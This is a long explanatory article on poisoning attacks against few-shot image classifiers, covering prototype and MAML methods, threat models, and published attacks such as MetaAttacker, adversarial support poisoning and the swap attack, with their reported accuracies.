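# Defending few-shot classifiers against adversarial support samples with simple methods

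## Few-shot classifiers and their support sets

A few-shot classifier sorts inputs into new classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes and needs many labelled photographs of each one, so adding a class means collecting more photographs and training again. A few-shot classifier does most of its learning beforehand, on other data, and takes the task's classes from a handful of examples that the user supplies, which are called the support set. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) lists applications in which labelled data are scarce, including rare species, medical images of uncommon conditions, fraud with few known cases and face recognition from a few pictures per person.

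An attacker who can alter the examples in the support set can change how the classifier handles later inputs without modifying the model. Researchers have proposed several simple defences. Some try to detect a corrupted support set before anyone relies on it, and others limit how much a corrupted example can change the result.

### A task with 25 images

Suppose a nature reserve wants to sort its camera pictures into five species: heron, egret, stork, crane and ibis. The staff label five photographs of each species. These 25 photographs are the support set, and each new picture is a query, an unlabelled input that the classifier must assign to one of the five species. This is a 5-way 5-shot task. A C-way K-shot task has C classes and K support samples per class, so its support set has C × K labelled samples. With five equally common classes, random guessing gets 20% of the queries right on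 average.

Twenty-five photographs are far too few to train an image network from scratch. The network would overfit, meaning it would memorise those photographs and fail on new ones. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) treats overfitting as the central difficulty of the field. The remedy is a feature extractor, a network that turns each input into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar inputs lie close together. Designers train it on other classes that have plenty of images.

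They often do this in episodes. An episode is a practice task in which the training program draws C classes from a large labelled collection, takes K images of each as a support set and some further images as queries, and adjusts the network so that it labels the queries correctly. The next episode uses other classes. After enough episodes, the network relies little on knowledge of any particular class and is good at comparing a query with whatever examples it receives, so the reserve's five species need not have appeared in training.

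### Turning a support set into a classifier

The simplest method averages. The feature extractor, written *g*, turns each support sample into a vector, and the mean of the K vectors of one class is that class's prototype:

$$e_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i^c)$$

Here $x_i^c$ is support sample number *i* of class *c*. A query *x* goes to the class with the nearest prototype:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(g(x),\, e_c\big)$$

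Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the five herons are at (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Their prototype is the average, (2, 2). If the egret prototype is (6, 5), a query at (3, 3) lies 1.4 from the heron prototype and 3.6 from the egret prototype, so the classifier labels it a heron. Real vectors are much longer (1,600 numbers in one experiment by Snell and colleagues), but the arithmetic is the same. Snell and colleagues also show that with squared Euclidean distance the rule is a linear classifier, with weights $2e_c$ and offset $-e_c^\top e_c$ for each class. The classifier uses the support set only to compute the C prototypes.

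A fixed distance may be a poor measure of similarity, so RelationNet, introduced in *Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017), learns the comparison instead. It sums the features that one network extracts from a class's support samples, joins the sum to the query's features, and passes both through a second network, which outputs a relation score between 0 and 1. In a 5-way task, each query gets five scores, and RelationNet predicts the class with the highest one. Neither network's weights change for a new task.

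In *Cross Attention Network for Few-shot Classification*, Hou, Chang and colleagues (2019) address a different weakness. When an image shows a class that the feature extractor was not trained on, the extractor tends to respond to objects from its training classes instead. In a photograph of a curtain, for example, it may respond to the chair in front. The Cross-Attention Network therefore keeps a separate vector for each position in the image and compares every position in the class's average with every position in the query. It uses these similarities to compute two attention maps, which give more weight to the regions that the class and the query have in common. It then averages over positions and chooses the class at the smallest cosine distance, which depends on the direction of two vectors but not their length. The support samples are still averaged, but the representation of a class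 now differs from one query to the next.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, uses the support set as training data in the ordinary sense. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, start from weights θ and take one or a few gradient steps, each a small change to the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the support set:

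$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta)$$

L<sub>S</sub> is the error on the support samples and α is the step size. One or two steps on 25 images would normally achieve little, so the earlier training phase optimizes the starting weights to make this short adaptation work well on new samples of the same task. A support sample in MAML changes the network's weights, whereas in the prototype method it only shifts a reference point.

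The approach that has since become common needs no few-shot training. A user freezes the weights of a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very broad collection of data, and puts a small classifier on top. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses CLIP from OpenAI and DINOv2 from Meta. The small classifier can be the prototype rule above or a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the vectors of the support samples.

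CLIP has an advantage over DINOv2 here, because its training matched images with captions. It has a text encoder whose vectors lie in the same space as the image vectors, so the phrase "a photo of a heron" can stand in for a heron. DINOv2 has no such text side and needs example images, as *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) explains. Many methods for CLIP blend the two sources. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, put a number on the blend. In their statistical model a class name is worth κ extra support images, and the best estimate of the class centre is

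$$\frac{K e_c + \kappa\, t_c}{K + \kappa}$$

where $t_c$ is the vector of the name. For CLIP they put κ at about 4. In the reserve's task the name would then carry 4/9 of the weight, or 44%, and an attacker who can only corrupt photographs does not reach that part. With DINOv2 the photographs carry all of it.

### What people use now, and the test datasets

The frozen model with a simple classifier has the strongest recent results. Bensaid and colleagues trained a regularised linear probe on frozen features from PE-Core, a newer model of the CLIP type, using class names as extra examples. Averaged over 11 datasets, it reached 87.1% accuracy with one image per class and 91.4% with 16. The best figures they found among 86 published result curves, all for a smaller CLIP model, were 76.1% and 86.8%. Most of that gap comes from the better features, since PE-Core gets 83.8% from class names alone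 and the same probe on CLIP's features does worse than the best published methods. The result is therefore evidence that elaborate adaptation adds little once the features are good, but much weaker evidence for this particular probe.

*ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark of marine molluscs, builds class prototypes from 1 to 20 images using fixed encoders. DINOv2 scored highest at every count, reaching 83.35% with 20 images. The encoders had already had full supervised training for the benchmark, which makes the test easier than a new task. *DINOv3* (2025) is the successor to DINOv2.

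The older designs are now used mainly as research standards. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues chose Prototypical Networks, RelationNet and the earlier Matching Networks (a weighted nearest-neighbour method) for their 2026 experiments because so much later work builds on them. They included MAML in their survey of the field but did not test it.

Two datasets recur in the experiments on attack and defence. miniImageNet has 60,000 colour photographs of 100 everyday classes, which researchers usually divide into 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, so its classes resemble one another far more closely. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, measured these accuracies on 5-way 5-shot tasks before any attack:

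| Classifier | miniImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| RelationNet | 72.7% | 84.2% |
| Cross-Attention Network | 78.7% | 89.0% |
| Prototypical Network | 66.2% | 72.4% |

The Prototypical Network had a much smaller feature extractor than the other two, so the table doesn't compare the methods fairly. The figures are probably also too optimistic, because the training and test classes come from the same collection. Across eight datasets, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that training on other classes of the same domain raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points over no prior training, while training on a different domain raised it by 23.75. A user with unusual images should expect a gain closer to 23.75 points.

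### Query attacks and support poisoning

An attacker can interfere with a few-shot classifier at two points. Write h(S, q) for the classifier's output on query q when its support set is S, and L for its error against the true label y. In a query attack the support set stays clean and the attacker adds a small change δ to the query:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(h(S,\, q+\delta),\, y\big)$$

In support poisoning the queries stay clean and the change goes into the support samples:

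$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(h(S+\delta,\, q),\, y\big)$$

*Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) draws this distinction. The paper points out that a query attack spoils one prediction and has to be repeated for the next picture, while a poisoned support set affects all the predictions that follow. At the reserve, a query attack means tampering with one camera image, but support poisoning could make the system miss most herons for as long as the staff keep the same 25 photographs. Support poisoning happens after the feature extractor has been trained, so a check of its weights would find nothing wrong.

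Most experiments set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most the attacker may change any pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 12/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 12. A person can still recognise a heron in an image changed by about this much.

Researchers disagree about how much else to allow the attacker. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the classifier to stop recognising one class, and who alters all K support samples of that class within the pixel budget but leaves their labels correct. Oldewage and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to make the whole classifier useless. They think it unlikely that anyone would control an entire support set of hundreds of images, and in their main experiment they corrupt 20% of the samples in every class. Wang and colleagues set no pixel budget. Their attacker may replace up to T support samples,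 including the labels, with anything, and the limit T applies either to the whole support set or to each class separately. With T = 2 in the reserve's task, the attacker could corrupt 2 of the 25 photographs if the limit applies to the whole set, and up to 10 if it applies to each class.

These attackers are hard to rank by strength. Wang's could replace a picture of a heron with one of a lorry but alters few samples, while Tan's has to keep the birds recognisable but controls all five pictures of one species. A defence that works against one may do nothing against the other.

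Papers agree more about what the attacker knows. They usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker also knows every clean support sample, the classification method and its settings. They make this assumption because they want a guarantee, and one that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less. An attacker can realistically know the feature extractor, since anyone can download the weights of CLIP or DINOv2, but is less likely to know which other photographs a user will pick. An attacker without the weights can use a transfer attack, which means preparing the corrupted samples on a substitute model and hoping that they also work on the real one.

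### How a corrupted sample reaches the user

The most obvious route for an attacker is the web. Wang and colleagues describe a user who downloads a few images of each class from the Internet, as most people would for the reserve's task. The attacker only needs to post altered heron photographs where a search will return them. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, similarly assume that users currently adapt models such as CLIP with small sets of data from many sources, some of them untrustworthy. An attacker might also submit images directly, if volunteers send in the reference photographs for a wildlife project or a face-recognition system lets people supply their own enrolment pictures.

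Checking a support set of 25 photographs by hand takes a minute and would expose a lorry labelled "heron", but not a correctly labelled heron with slightly altered pixels. Wang and colleagues report that they found such images very hard to pick out by eye. A better reason to doubt the threat is that, as the same researchers concede, an attacker may have no access at all when the samples are few and come from a trusted source. If the reserve's staff took all 25 photographs themselves and nobody else could write to the folder, support poisoning would not be a serious worry. The attack on a whole class also requires access to all five pictures of that class, which is plausible when they come from one website and much less so when they come from five.

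### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of queries of the attacked class that the classifier gets wrong. If the attacker has corrupted the heron photographs, and the classifier then mislabels 40 of 50 clean heron queries, the attack success rate is 80%. The formula in Tan and colleagues counts every misclassified query of that class, even one that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. Their Prototypical Network has a clean accuracy of 66.2% on miniImageNet, so it would show an attack success rate of roughly 34% with no attacker present. The reported rates are best compared with that baseline.

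The usual measure for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each support set a score, with higher scores for more suspicious sets, and AUROC is the probability that a random corrupted set scores above a random clean one. For example, if three clean sets score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three corrupted sets score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the corrupted set scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean sets above corrupted ones.

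AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but running a detector requires one. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three corrupted sets but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.7 raises no false alarms but misses one corrupted set. No threshold separates these six sets perfectly, and which error is worse depends on how much a missed attack would harm the user.

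## Why a few examples carry so much weight

A prototype is an average, so each of the K support samples of a class contributes 1/K of it. If an attacker moves one sample's feature vector by *d*, the prototype moves by *d*/K:

$$e_c' = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i^c) + d\Big) = e_c + \frac{d}{K}$$

Suppose each feature vector is a single number, and class A has five supports at 0 while class B has five at 10. The prototypes are 0 and 10, the boundary is halfway between them, at 5, and the classifier correctly assigns a query at 3 to A. If an attacker moves one of A's supports to −40, A's prototype shifts to −40/5 = −8 and the boundary to (−8 + 10)/2 = 1. The query at 3 is now 11 away from A's prototype and 7 away from B's, so the classifier labels it B. With 500 supports per class, the same change would move A's prototype only to −0.08 and the boundary to 4.96, and the classifier would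 still assign the query to A.

A larger support set helps against an attacker who can corrupt a fixed number of samples, but not against one who can corrupt a fixed share. Oldewage and colleagues let their attacker corrupt 20% of each class, which is 1 sample in 5 or 100 in 500. In both cases, moving those samples to −40 puts the prototype at −8. Tan and colleagues let their attacker control all K samples of a class, so moving each sample by 8 moves the prototype by 8. An attacker who controls one sample in five has to move that sample by 40 to get the same shift.

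Random errors in clean samples point in different directions, so they partly cancel when the samples are averaged. If single samples scatter around the true class centre with standard deviation *s*, the average of K random samples scatters with standard deviation *s*/√K. An attacker pushes every corrupted sample the same way, so those shifts don't cancel.

Some systems limit how far one sample can shift the average. Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, scale every feature vector to length 1. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so changing one of five samples can shift their average by at most 0.4. That rules out a jump like the one to −40, but scaling also brings the classes closer together, and 0.4 may still be a large part of the gap between two similar birds. Without scaling, one sample can shift a plain average by any amount, which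 is why a later section uses trimmed distances.

### From pixels to features

The line example let the attacker place a feature vector directly. A real attacker can only change pixels, often by amounts that a person would not notice, and has to rely on the feature extractor to turn the small change into a large one. For small changes δ the extractor is roughly linear:

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + J\,\delta$$

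J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the feature vector changes when one colour value changes by one step. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) applies the same expansion to CLIP's image encoder. The product Jδ can be large because each of its entries adds up one term per colour value. A miniImageNet picture has 84 × 84 pixels with three colour values each, or 21,168 values. Suppose a one-step increase in any of them changes one feature by 0.0001, upwards for some values and downwards for others. An attacker who knows the signs and can change each value by up to 12 steps (a budget of 12/255) can make all 21,168 contributions point the same way, for a total of 12 × 0.0001 × 21,168, or about 25. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels and typically changes the feature by about 0.17, which is smaller by a factor of √21,168, or about 145. Real networks are not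 linear over the whole budget, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Experiments confirm that the features move. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that takes a source image and a target image of another class. It searches within a pixel budget for a version of the source whose inner features match the target's. The result looks like the source to a person, but the network's later layers receive something close to the target. This attack suits support poisoning because it lets the attacker choose *d*. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared altered images with genuine ImageNet photographs and found that the great majority had features close to those of the attacker's target class. Features also move in newer extractors. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot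 Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports a clear shift in CLIP's vectors even at small budgets, although a measurable shift may still be too small to change a label.

The classifier compares every later query with the shifted prototypes. If class A's queries are spread evenly from −5 to 5, the classifier mislabels 40% of them when the boundary moves from 5 to 1. The user may not notice these errors. Bontonou and colleagues point out that few-shot users normally have no validation set, because every labelled sample goes into the support set.

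### Misleading photographs that nobody altered

In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) found that a few-shot classifier's accuracy could be as low as 4% or as high as 95% depending on the support set, even when every sample was a genuine, correctly labelled photograph from the usual dataset.

For each 5-way task, they set aside 400 candidate supports and 200 queries per class. Their search starts from a random set of supports. At the first support position, it tries every candidate from that class and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the queries. It then does the same at each remaining position, and makes three passes through all the positions. In a 1-shot task, one pass takes about 2,000 trials, out of roughly ten trillion possible combinations, so the true minimum accuracy may be lower than the one the search finds. To find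 the best set, they run the same search but keep the candidate that gives the highest accuracy.

One task had the classes snail, red pepper, bed, plain and telephone. Accuracy was 73.5% with the first snail photograph tried and 53.8% with the worst one. Adding the worst red pepper photograph lowered it to 37%, and adding the worst photographs for the other three classes lowered it to 2.9%.

They ran the search on six methods, including MAML and Prototypical Networks. Meta-Curvature is a relative of MAML, while R2D2 and two versions of MetaOptNet keep the feature extractor fixed and fit a linear classifier to the supports. These are the results for 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet:

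| Method | Worst supports | Random supports | Best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10.2% | 57.7% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Curvature | 5.8% | 60.5% | 75.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | 9.5% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| R2D2 | 12.0% | 72.0% | 86.6% |
| MetaOptNet (ridge regression) | 9.8% | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| MetaOptNet (support vector machine) | 9.5% | 75.5% | 85.4% |

Accuracy in all the worst cases is below 20%, which is about what random guessing or uninformative examples would score. It falls below that only if the chosen images systematically send queries to the wrong classes, for instance because the heron photographs have egret-like features and the egret photographs have heron-like ones. Adding support images raises worst-case accuracy only slowly, from 4.7% with one image per class to 15.4% with ten for Prototypical Networks.

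The search uses the same 1,000 queries to pick the supports and to measure accuracy, so some of the drop will be specific to those queries. But with that many queries, this overlap can hardly account for a fall of 60 points.

Agarwal and colleagues inspected the images that the search had picked and found mostly ordinary pictures, with a few exceptions such as a mobile phone labelled "telephone". The 10-shot results are better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on mislabelled or odd images, since a handful of them could not supply ten bad examples for every class. Agarwal and colleagues also report that 3,335 of the 3,991 combinations tried in one task gave less than 50% accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of how common bad sets are, because most of those combinations already contained images that the search had picked for being bad.

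Random draws give a better idea of how common such low accuracies are. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, ran 500 random 5-way 1-shot tasks on miniImageNet with one of the stronger methods of the time. Accuracy averaged 69%, ranging from 37% on the worst task to nearly 100% on the best. The standard deviation was about 10 points, partly because the classes also changed from task to task. An accuracy of 5% would lie more than six standard deviations below the mean. A user who picks photographs at random may therefore lose 30 points through bad luck, but will practically never see accuracies as low as those in the table.

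Part of the weakness exists without any perturbation, because an attacker who can influence which real photographs a user downloads can do harm with correct labels and unaltered pixels. A defence that looks for altered pixels would not detect this. The attacker would be unlikely to reach the search's 5%, because the search had labelled queries to test against and controlled every class at once. Still, the choice of a single photograph in the snail task made a difference of about 20 points.

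Careful selection of support samples improves performance much less than malicious selection reduces it. *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (Pecher, Srba and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 ways of choosing supports, such as taking the most typical or the most varied samples. For Prototypical Networks, MAML and ordinary fine-tuning, the gain over random choice was at most 3 percentage points. With 30 to 40 samples per class, the choice of strategy hardly mattered.

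### How far apart the classes have to be

The feature extractors in these experiments were reasonably good at separating classes. In one test task that Agarwal and colleagues examined, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy. With only the worst single example per class, the same features gave 2.9%. They attribute the drop to few-shot learning needing a larger margin (more empty space between classes) than learning from plentiful data.

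A simple geometric argument shows how much larger. Suppose all the vectors of class A lie within a radius *r* of A's centre, those of class B lie within *r* of B's centre, and the centres are a distance D apart. If D is greater than 2*r*, the two groups don't overlap, and enough data will reveal a boundary between them. With one support per class, the query goes to the nearer support. A query from A is at most 2*r* from any support of A, and at least D − 2*r* from any support of B. The right answer is certain for every choice of supports only if

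$$D > 4r$$

On the line, let A run from −3 to 3 and B from 7 to 13, so that *r* = 3 and D = 10. The classes are 4 apart, but if the user happens to pick −3 and 7 as supports, the boundary falls at 2 and the classifier mislabels A's queries between 2 and 3. Averaging more supports does not relax the condition, because the average of several points near the edge of a class is also near the edge. It only makes such a choice less likely by chance, which fits the poor 10-shot results.

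Agarwal and colleagues prove a version for two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes in *n* dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each dimension and centres at μ and −μ. If the length of μ is (n + √(2nt) + 2t)σ for some t > 0, a random pair of supports gives a classifier with a negligible error rate, with probability at least (1 − e<sup>−t</sup>)². For the 2,560 dimensions of MetaOptNet's features and t = 3, each centre has to lie about 2,690σ from the midpoint, and the guarantee holds for at least 90% of pairs. This condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so the theorem doesn't imply that classes closer than this must fail. It is also very loose, because a typical point is only √2,560, or about 51, standard deviations from its centre, and the radius argument therefore requires far less separation.

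The main evidence for the margin explanation comes from an attempt to fix the problem with adversarial training, which means finding the inputs that hurt a model most and training on them. Agarwal and colleagues continued training three of the methods on the worst supports that the search could find, instead of random ones. This worked on tasks made from the training classes. For the support-vector version of MetaOptNet on CIFAR-FS, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, worst-case accuracy on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 93.5%, and the plotted classes were tighter and further apart. But on tasks with new classes, which few-shot classifiers are meant to handle, worst-case accuracy went from 5.3% to 5.0%. The training had widened the margins only between classes the model had already seen.

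### Sensitivity with pretrained features

Those networks were small, with four to twelve layers, and present-day users are more likely to start from CLIP or DINOv2. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a reason to expect better behaviour from such models. They measure the spread of a class only along the line that joins its centre to another class's centre, and divide by the squared distance between the centres:

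$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\text{variance of class } i \text{ along the line from } i \text{ to } j}{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2}$$

With many supports and similar spreads, the chance of mistaking class *i* for class *j* is at most about 4Ṽ. If A has a standard deviation of 2 on the line and the centres are 10 apart, Ṽ is 4/100 and the error is at most 16%. The bound is loose because it has to cover every possible shape of class. For a bell-shaped class, the error would be under 1%. When Luthra and colleagues trained four kinds of network without labels, Ṽ fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while the total spread of the classes shrank much less. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) had already used this kind of measure to explain how few-shot error can be low while the total spread stays large.

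The remaining spread lies mostly in directions that don't separate the classes, such as the background behind a bird. It does little harm when averaged over hundreds of samples, but with only a few it shifts the prototypes, and the bound contains extra terms for this that shrink as K grows. An adversarial support can also use these directions to change a prediction. Suppose the prototypes of A and B are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and a query is at (3, 0). If one of A's five supports moves by 40 at right angles to the line between the prototypes, A's prototype moves to (0, 8). Its squared distance from the query is now 9 + 64 = 73, against 49 for B, so the query is classified as B even though the support moved no closer to B. A small Ṽ is therefore good evidence that the classifier will work with typical supports, but much weaker evidence that it will work with adversarially chosen ones.

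Luthra and colleagues also tested their bound on real models, using frozen CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and other encoders on two-class tasks from miniImageNet. The bound followed the measured error closely, but these tests also drew the supports at random and averaged the results. Several of the encoders had trained on ImageNet, the source of miniImageNet's pictures, so the classes were hardly new to them.

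Other recent measurements differ on how much random draws matter. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) estimated directions for pattern, hue and shape in frozen visual features. The direction from one image per value had an average cosine similarity of only 0.466 with the direction from all the images, an angle of about 62 degrees. But in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026), redrawing the support set five times changed the score by a standard deviation of only about one point, with either 1 example or 50. Five draws can show that the choice of examples usually matters little in that task, but they would almost certainly miss a rare set that performs very badly.

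None of these studies repeated the search for the worst support examples. Stronger features very likely reduce the accuracy lost to an unlucky draw. They may also raise the lowest accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021, but no one has yet measured by how much.

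## How corrupted support sets are made and what they do

The search by Agarwal and colleagues could only pick bad supports from photographs that already existed. An attacker who can change pixels can turn a good photograph into a bad support sample. In practice, the attacker maximises the classifier's total error over a set Q of clean queries with known labels, and keeps every pixel change within the budget ε:

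$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{(q,\,y)\in Q} L\big(h(S+\delta,\, q),\, y\big)$$

Most attackers solve this with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which in this case climbs towards a higher error. The attacker builds the classifier from the current support set, measures its error on Q, and computes for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase that error. Each value then moves by a small step η in the harmful direction, and any value that has left the budget goes back to its edge:

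$$x_{j+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_j + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_j} L)\big)$$

With a budget of 8 and a step size of 0.2, a colour value of 100 always stays between 92 and 108, and it needs 40 steps in the same direction to reach either end. Attackers typically run 50 to 100 steps.

Support poisoning changes the classifier at every step of the attack, whereas a query attack leaves it fixed. The attacker therefore has to differentiate through the procedure that builds the classifier. For prototypes, that procedure is an average. For MAML, it is a series of gradient steps, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software can compute with some more computation. But the attacker can also optimise all the altered samples together, so that they push the classifier in the same direction.

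The attacker usually doesn't have the queries that the user will submit later. The attacks differ mainly in what they use for Q instead.

### MetaAttacker

In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) present MetaAttacker, an algorithm that lets the classifier adapt to altered support images and then measures its error on the clean versions. A classifier that no longer recognises the original heron photographs will probably fail on new herons too. The attacker needs the model's weights but no photographs beyond the 25 in the support set.

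Besides the pixel budget of 8/255, MetaAttacker has a limit *k* on the number of images it may alter, and it chooses them greedily. It first attacks each of the 25 images separately and keeps the one that raises the error most. It then attacks that image together with each of the other 24, keeps the most damaging pair, and continues adding images this way until it has *k*. Choosing ten images takes 205 runs of the attack, compared with 3,268,760 to try every possible set of ten. Greedy selection can miss the most damaging set, so a more thorough search might do more damage than Xu and colleagues measured.

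These are MAML's accuracies on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, for different numbers of adaptation steps:

| Support set | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 image altered | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 images altered | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 images altered | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 images altered | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| Random noise in 10 images | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

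Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which the unattacked classifier scored above 55%, so the clean figures are slightly inflated. Over all tasks, MAML reached 58.8% with one step.

With one step, a single altered image lowers accuracy by 15 points. Ten altered images lower it to 16.2%, which is below both chance and the 23.4% that the same network reaches when it adapts from random weights. The attack therefore removes the whole benefit of MAML's earlier training. Random noise within the same budget lowers accuracy by about one point, as expected if most of the noise cancels out when the network computes the features.

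More adaptation steps help MAML a little. Increasing the number of steps from one to ten reduces the drop in accuracy from 15 points to 10 when one image is altered, and from 47 points to 44 when ten are altered.

Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters on which MAML scores 99% or more, was harder to attack. One altered image lowered one-step accuracy only from 99.0% to 96.2%, and ten lowered it to 61.4%. The budget was 0.3 of the full brightness range, about ten times the budget for miniImageNet. The characters are probably much further apart in feature space than everyday photographs, so the attacker has to move a sample further to do the same harm.

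### Corrupting one class to break another

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the classifier fail on one target class. When they altered all five images of that class, MAML recognised only about 10% of its queries. When they altered only images of a different class, MAML still lost accuracy on the target class, most clearly when it took a single adaptation step. On Omniglot, altering the target class's own images badly hurt Prototypical Networks, but altering images of another class had hardly any effect.

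Xu and colleagues report this difference without explaining it, but it follows from how the two methods use the support set. MAML adds up the errors on all 25 images and changes one shared set of weights to reduce the total, so an altered egret photograph changes the weights the network uses to recognise herons. In a Prototypical Network, the heron prototype is the average of the heron vectors alone, so altering an egret photograph cannot move it.

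Moving the egret prototype can still do some harm, because it shifts the boundary between the two classes. In the earlier example, class A's queries are spread evenly along a line from −5 to 5, with A's prototype at 0 and B's at 10. If the attacker moves B's prototype to 2, the boundary falls at 1 and the classifier mislabels 40% of A's queries. But the boundary is always halfway between the prototypes, so A's prototype stays on A's side of it. If A's queries are spread symmetrically around that prototype, moving B's prototype can never cause the classifier to mislabel more than half of them. Moving A's own prototype to −20 while B's stays at 10 puts the boundary at −5, so the classifier mislabels all of A's queries.

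### Adversarial support poisoning

Oldewage and colleagues call their 2022 attack adversarial support poisoning and describe it as the first poisoning attack on trained few-shot classifiers, although Xu and colleagues had published theirs two years earlier. Their Q is a seed query set, made up of labelled images of the task's classes that the attacker collects separately. They optimise the supports against the seed queries, then measure accuracy on up to 50 query sets that the attack never used.

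Their main target is Simple CNAPs, which compares queries with prototypes but first uses the whole support set to compute scaling factors for the layers of its feature extractor. A corrupted sample can therefore shift its own class's prototype and also change how the extractor processes every other image, including the queries.

The attacker altered 20% of the samples in every class, with a budget of 5% of the colour range, or about 13/255. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets in which the number of classes varies from task to task. The last column gives the result of a simpler attack, the swap attack:

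| Dataset | Clean | Poisoned, seed queries | Poisoned, new queries | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

Accuracy is higher on new queries than on the seed queries, so part of the attack is specific to the images it was tuned on. Most of the damage still carries over to new queries, which are the ones that matter to a user. Sketches and digits were the most robust to the attack, much as Omniglot was to MetaAttacker.

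In the swap attack, the attacker trains a classifier on the clean support set and creates adversarial queries by altering each image separately until the classifier mislabels it. The attacker then puts these images into the support set under their correct labels. For example, an altered heron whose extracted features resemble an egret's pulls the heron prototype towards the egrets. The swap attack takes much less compute than adversarial support poisoning because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the adaptation procedure, but it doesn't optimize the images for their combined effect. Across the nine datasets that Oldewage and colleagues plot, the swap attack removed between 5% and 53% of the clean accuracy, and adversarial support poisoning removed between 24% and 91%.

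### What happens on another feature extractor

The advantage of joint optimisation disappears when the attacker doesn't have the user's model. Oldewage and colleagues used one Simple CNAPs model to alter the support images, then gave them to a second model whose feature extractor had the same basic architecture and similar training but no task-dependent scaling. On CIFAR-100, with half the support set altered, the second model's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.9% under adversarial support poisoning and to 29.9% under the swap attack, a difference well within the margin of error.

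This test allowed changes of up to 30% of the colour range, much more than in the main experiment. Oldewage and colleagues call such changes mostly imperceptible, which is doubtful for a shift of up to 77 steps out of 255. The higher limit also nearly closed the gap between the two attacks on the original model, where one cut accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6% and the other cut it to 6.6%.

On ImageNet, the swap attack transferred to a second model better than the more elaborate adversarial support poisoning did. With the same 30% budget, adversarial support poisoning lowered the second model's accuracy from 43.6% to 36.1%. The swap attack lowered it to 32.2%, even though it had only reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 46.3% on the model used to prepare it.

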